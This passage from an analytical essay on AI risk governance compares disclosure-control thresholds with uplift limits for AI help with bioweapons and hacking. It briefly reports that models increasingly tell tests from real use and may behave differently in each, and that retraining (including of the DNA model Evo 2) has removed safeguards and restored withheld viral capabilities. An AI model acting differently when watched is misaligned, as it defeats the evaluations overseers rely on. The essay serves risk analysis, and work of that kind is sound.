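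Such a score depends on how much computation the tester allows. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that always fails under one limit might therefore succeed under a higher one. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), so they may behave differently in each. By contrast, the groups in a table of patients stay the same regardless of who counts them or how long the count takes.

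Converting a score into a risk also requires figures that no test of the model can supply, such as the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues found enough evidence about these figures to attempt an estimate for cyberattacks, but too little to support any number for biological weapons.

Experts in disclosure control also have to judge how likely an attack is, so a defender of the comparison could reply that 1/k is not the whole risk either. For a public release, however, these experts assume that somebody will attack, and they can then work out the chance of success from the size of each group. A developer that assumed a biological attack would still need trials on people to find out how likely it was to succeed. The condition therefore does not transfer to biological weapons, though it transfers partly to hacking, to the extent that a simulated network resembles a real one.

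### Failures that can correct the limit

A limit that is too loose does less damage if failures are small and frequent, because somebody can notice them and tighten the limit. Cybercrime might allow this kind of correction, since the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. But the effect of one model would be hard to see. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion for worldwide damage each year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $10 billion caused by one model would be too small to detect given that uncertainty, although investigators might find signs of it in individual cases.

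Biological disasters are too rare for this kind of learning. Suppose a regulator believes that a model adds 0.001 disasters a year, but the true figure is 0.01. The chance of seeing no such disaster in ten years is about 90 per cent, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from a decade without one, and the first clear evidence of the error could be a pandemic.

Developers could learn from near misses instead, such as failed plots and attempts that their safeguards blocked. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that participation in incident databases is voluntary and that the databases are not designed to work together. Failures have also shaped disclosure control less than the comparison implies, since its usual limits came from older rules about tables rather than from known attacks. Developers could slowly correct a limit for cyberattacks through experience, so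 the condition partly transfers there, but it does not transfer to biological weapons.

### An attack that is safe to commission

A firm hired to try to identify patients from a clinical report can stop once it has a name, tell the client and destroy its notes. But testers who want to know whether a model can help someone make a pandemic virus cannot safely have anyone make the virus, so they have to use harmless substitutes or written plans. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that more realistic tests are often slow and expensive, and may create security risks.

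Testing safeguards is easier, because the testers can stop as soon as the model gives a forbidden answer. Outsiders can also test whether a safeguard survives further training. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a test of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had kept its training data free of genomes from viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained the model further on human-infecting viruses. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

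The experiment showed that leaving out data gives no lasting protection when anyone can retrain the model. It also produced a model with some of the ability the developers had tried to withhold, so even tests like this need secure handling. The condition partly carries over, because outsiders can attack the safeguards but cannot ethically test the whole route to a weapon.

### An object that stays as the expert judged it

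A published file stays the same while outsiders' data and software improve. The world around an AI model changes in the same way, but the model may change too, because its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer.

This is manageable when the model runs on the developer's computers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing again after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. If the results are bad, the developer can withdraw the model.

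Downloaded weights are as hard to recall as a downloaded file, and anyone who has them can alter them. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), further training has already removed safeguards from open-weight models and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. A technique for locking the weights of DNA models can make such retraining less effective but does not prevent it.

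A developer could instead retrain its own model to be as dangerous as possible and test that version before publishing the weights, much as a privacy expert assumes that an outsider knows every quasi-identifier. The test would cover the methods known on the day of release, but not the tools that people attach a year later. The condition transfers to a model on the developer's computers if the developer repeats the tests after every important change, but not to downloadable weights. Those are harder to judge in advance than a published file because people who download them can give them new abilities.

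### Whether the numbers worked in disclosure control

Even a close resemblance between the two fields would be of little use if the thresholds had never protected anyone. "Workable" could mean that the thresholds let organisations reach and defend decisions, or that they made patients safer.

There is good evidence that numerical limits helped organisations make decisions and helped others check them. Drug companies prepare clinical reports to meet the 0.09 limit, and Cohen could show that the EdX file did not meet the limit its own team had set.

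There is much less evidence that the limits made patients safer. To find out whether the choice of limit matters, researchers would have to try to re-identify patients in similar files held to different limits, such as 0.05 and 0.2, and count the correct matches. No such comparison appears to exist.

Critics can therefore argue that the numbers mainly determine who is liable. Cohen observes that practitioners claim only to meet the regulations, which let them assume a limited attacker, and not the stricter standards of security researchers. In *A More Practical Approach to HIPAA Expert Determination*, the health-data company Datavant promotes a method intended to support "defensible determinations" while preserving more of the data's usefulness. Datavant also requires the overall risk to remain very small, so promoting this method doesn't show that it neglects patients, but its clients are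 the organisations that have to defend a release.

Having to defend a decision can also help protect patients, because it gives experts a reason to write down their assumptions and hospitals that risk a fine a reason to be careful. Liability would do much less after a pandemic, because no company could compensate a million families and California's AI law caps its fine at $1 million.

The premise about disclosure control is therefore true if "workable" means that people can use the limits to make decisions that others can check. But there is little evidence that the particular limits chosen kept people safe, and a limit on AI help with weapons would have to do that.

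### A million users and ten models

Suppose a regulator allows an uplift of up to 3, and a company releases a model with an uplift of 2.9 and no safeguards. One user in 100,000 makes a serious attempt to cause a disaster each year, and 0.1 per cent of these attempts would succeed without the model. The regulator wants the model to add at most 0.001 disasters a year.

| Users | Attempts a year | Added disasters a year | Highest acceptable uplift |
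|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00019 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.019 | 1.1 |

The model meets the uplift limit in both rows, but with a million users it adds 19 times as many disasters as the regulator wanted to allow. The 1/k limit in disclosure control doesn't depend on the size of the dataset either, but the total harm in that case consists of many small harms. For uplift, the regulator would have to limit the added harm directly or require stronger safeguards as the number of users grows. With a million users, the safeguards would have to stop about 95% of attackers.

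Anterola and colleagues make a similar calculation for a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. They offer the figure only as an illustration, because it depends on their assumptions about each form of release.

Ten models that each meet a limit can also exceed it together, because small increases add up from one release to the next or because an attacker can try all ten.

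The earlier example assumed two attempts a year, a 0.1 per cent chance of success without AI, an uplift of 3, and safeguards that stop four attackers in five. One such model adds 0.0008 disasters a year, which meets the limit of 0.001. With ten equally capable models whose safeguards fail independently, an attacker has an 89 per cent chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.8^10), and together the models add about 0.0036 disasters a year. If any trick that defeats one model defeats all ten, the total stays at 0.0008. A company cannot tell which case is closer to the truth by testing only its own model.

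A shared risk budget might help. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that a developer divide its acceptable risk among capabilities such as coding. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models, and points out that the total can be acceptable even when one part exceeds its share. Both divide the budget within a single developer or system, but the ten-model case requires dividing it among competitors.

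Adding up the danger from ten models is harder than adding up two hospitals' epsilons, because the danger one company's model adds depends on what its competitors have released and how well they protect it. Somebody would need access to all ten models and the authority to tell the last company that the budget was already used up. A limit on a single model's uplift cannot account for either the million users or the ten models.

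### Permit, trigger or record

How accurate a number has to be depends on its use. When it serves as a permit, a release goes ahead only if the result is within the limit, which is roughly how drug companies use the 0.09 threshold. An error near the limit either stops a harmless release or allows a dangerous one. Current uplift trials, such as the one for Claude Opus 4, are too imprecise to serve as permits.

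A trigger requires a developer to add safeguards when a result reaches a set level. The regulator can deliberately set that level low, because a false alarm leads to expense and inconvenience but not deaths. Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for hacking: a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed budget. They state that this trigger is not a rule for deciding whether to release a model.

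They also try to prevent a single lucky run from setting off the trigger by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement. After one success in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. This is acceptable for a trigger but would be a serious flaw in a permit.

With a small change of wording, a company can turn a threshold that rules out release into one that triggers safeguards. *Silent Revision* (2026) quotes a framework that originally ruled out external release of a model whose evaluations showed a "high" risk. A later version allows deployment if the developer has implemented and validated measures that reduce the risk to moderate. The change may be sensible, since a capable model with strong safeguards can be safer than a weaker one without them. But a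 reader who remembers only that "high" is the limit would not know that a model with that result can now be deployed once such measures are in place.

A number can also record what a developer believed, so that others can check it later. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, risk-management standards call for comparing predictions with outcomes. That comparison is nearly useless for a disaster that a company expects once in a thousand years. But the company could also forecast events that can be checked within months, such as whether outsiders will find a general way around its safeguards or whether the next uplift trial will exceed a certain result.

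Suppose a company makes twenty unrelated forecasts of this kind, gives each event a 10 per cent chance, and six of the events happen. If the 10 per cent figure were right, six or more would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. The company and its regulator would have strong evidence of overconfidence without waiting for a catastrophe.

A forecasting record cannot stop a release by itself, and a company that chose its own questions could pick easy ones. A regulator could choose the questions instead, and require a larger safety margin from companies whose past estimates had been too low. Accurate forecasts about safeguards would not prove that a company was right about pandemics, but repeated bad forecasts would be a good reason to doubt its other estimates.
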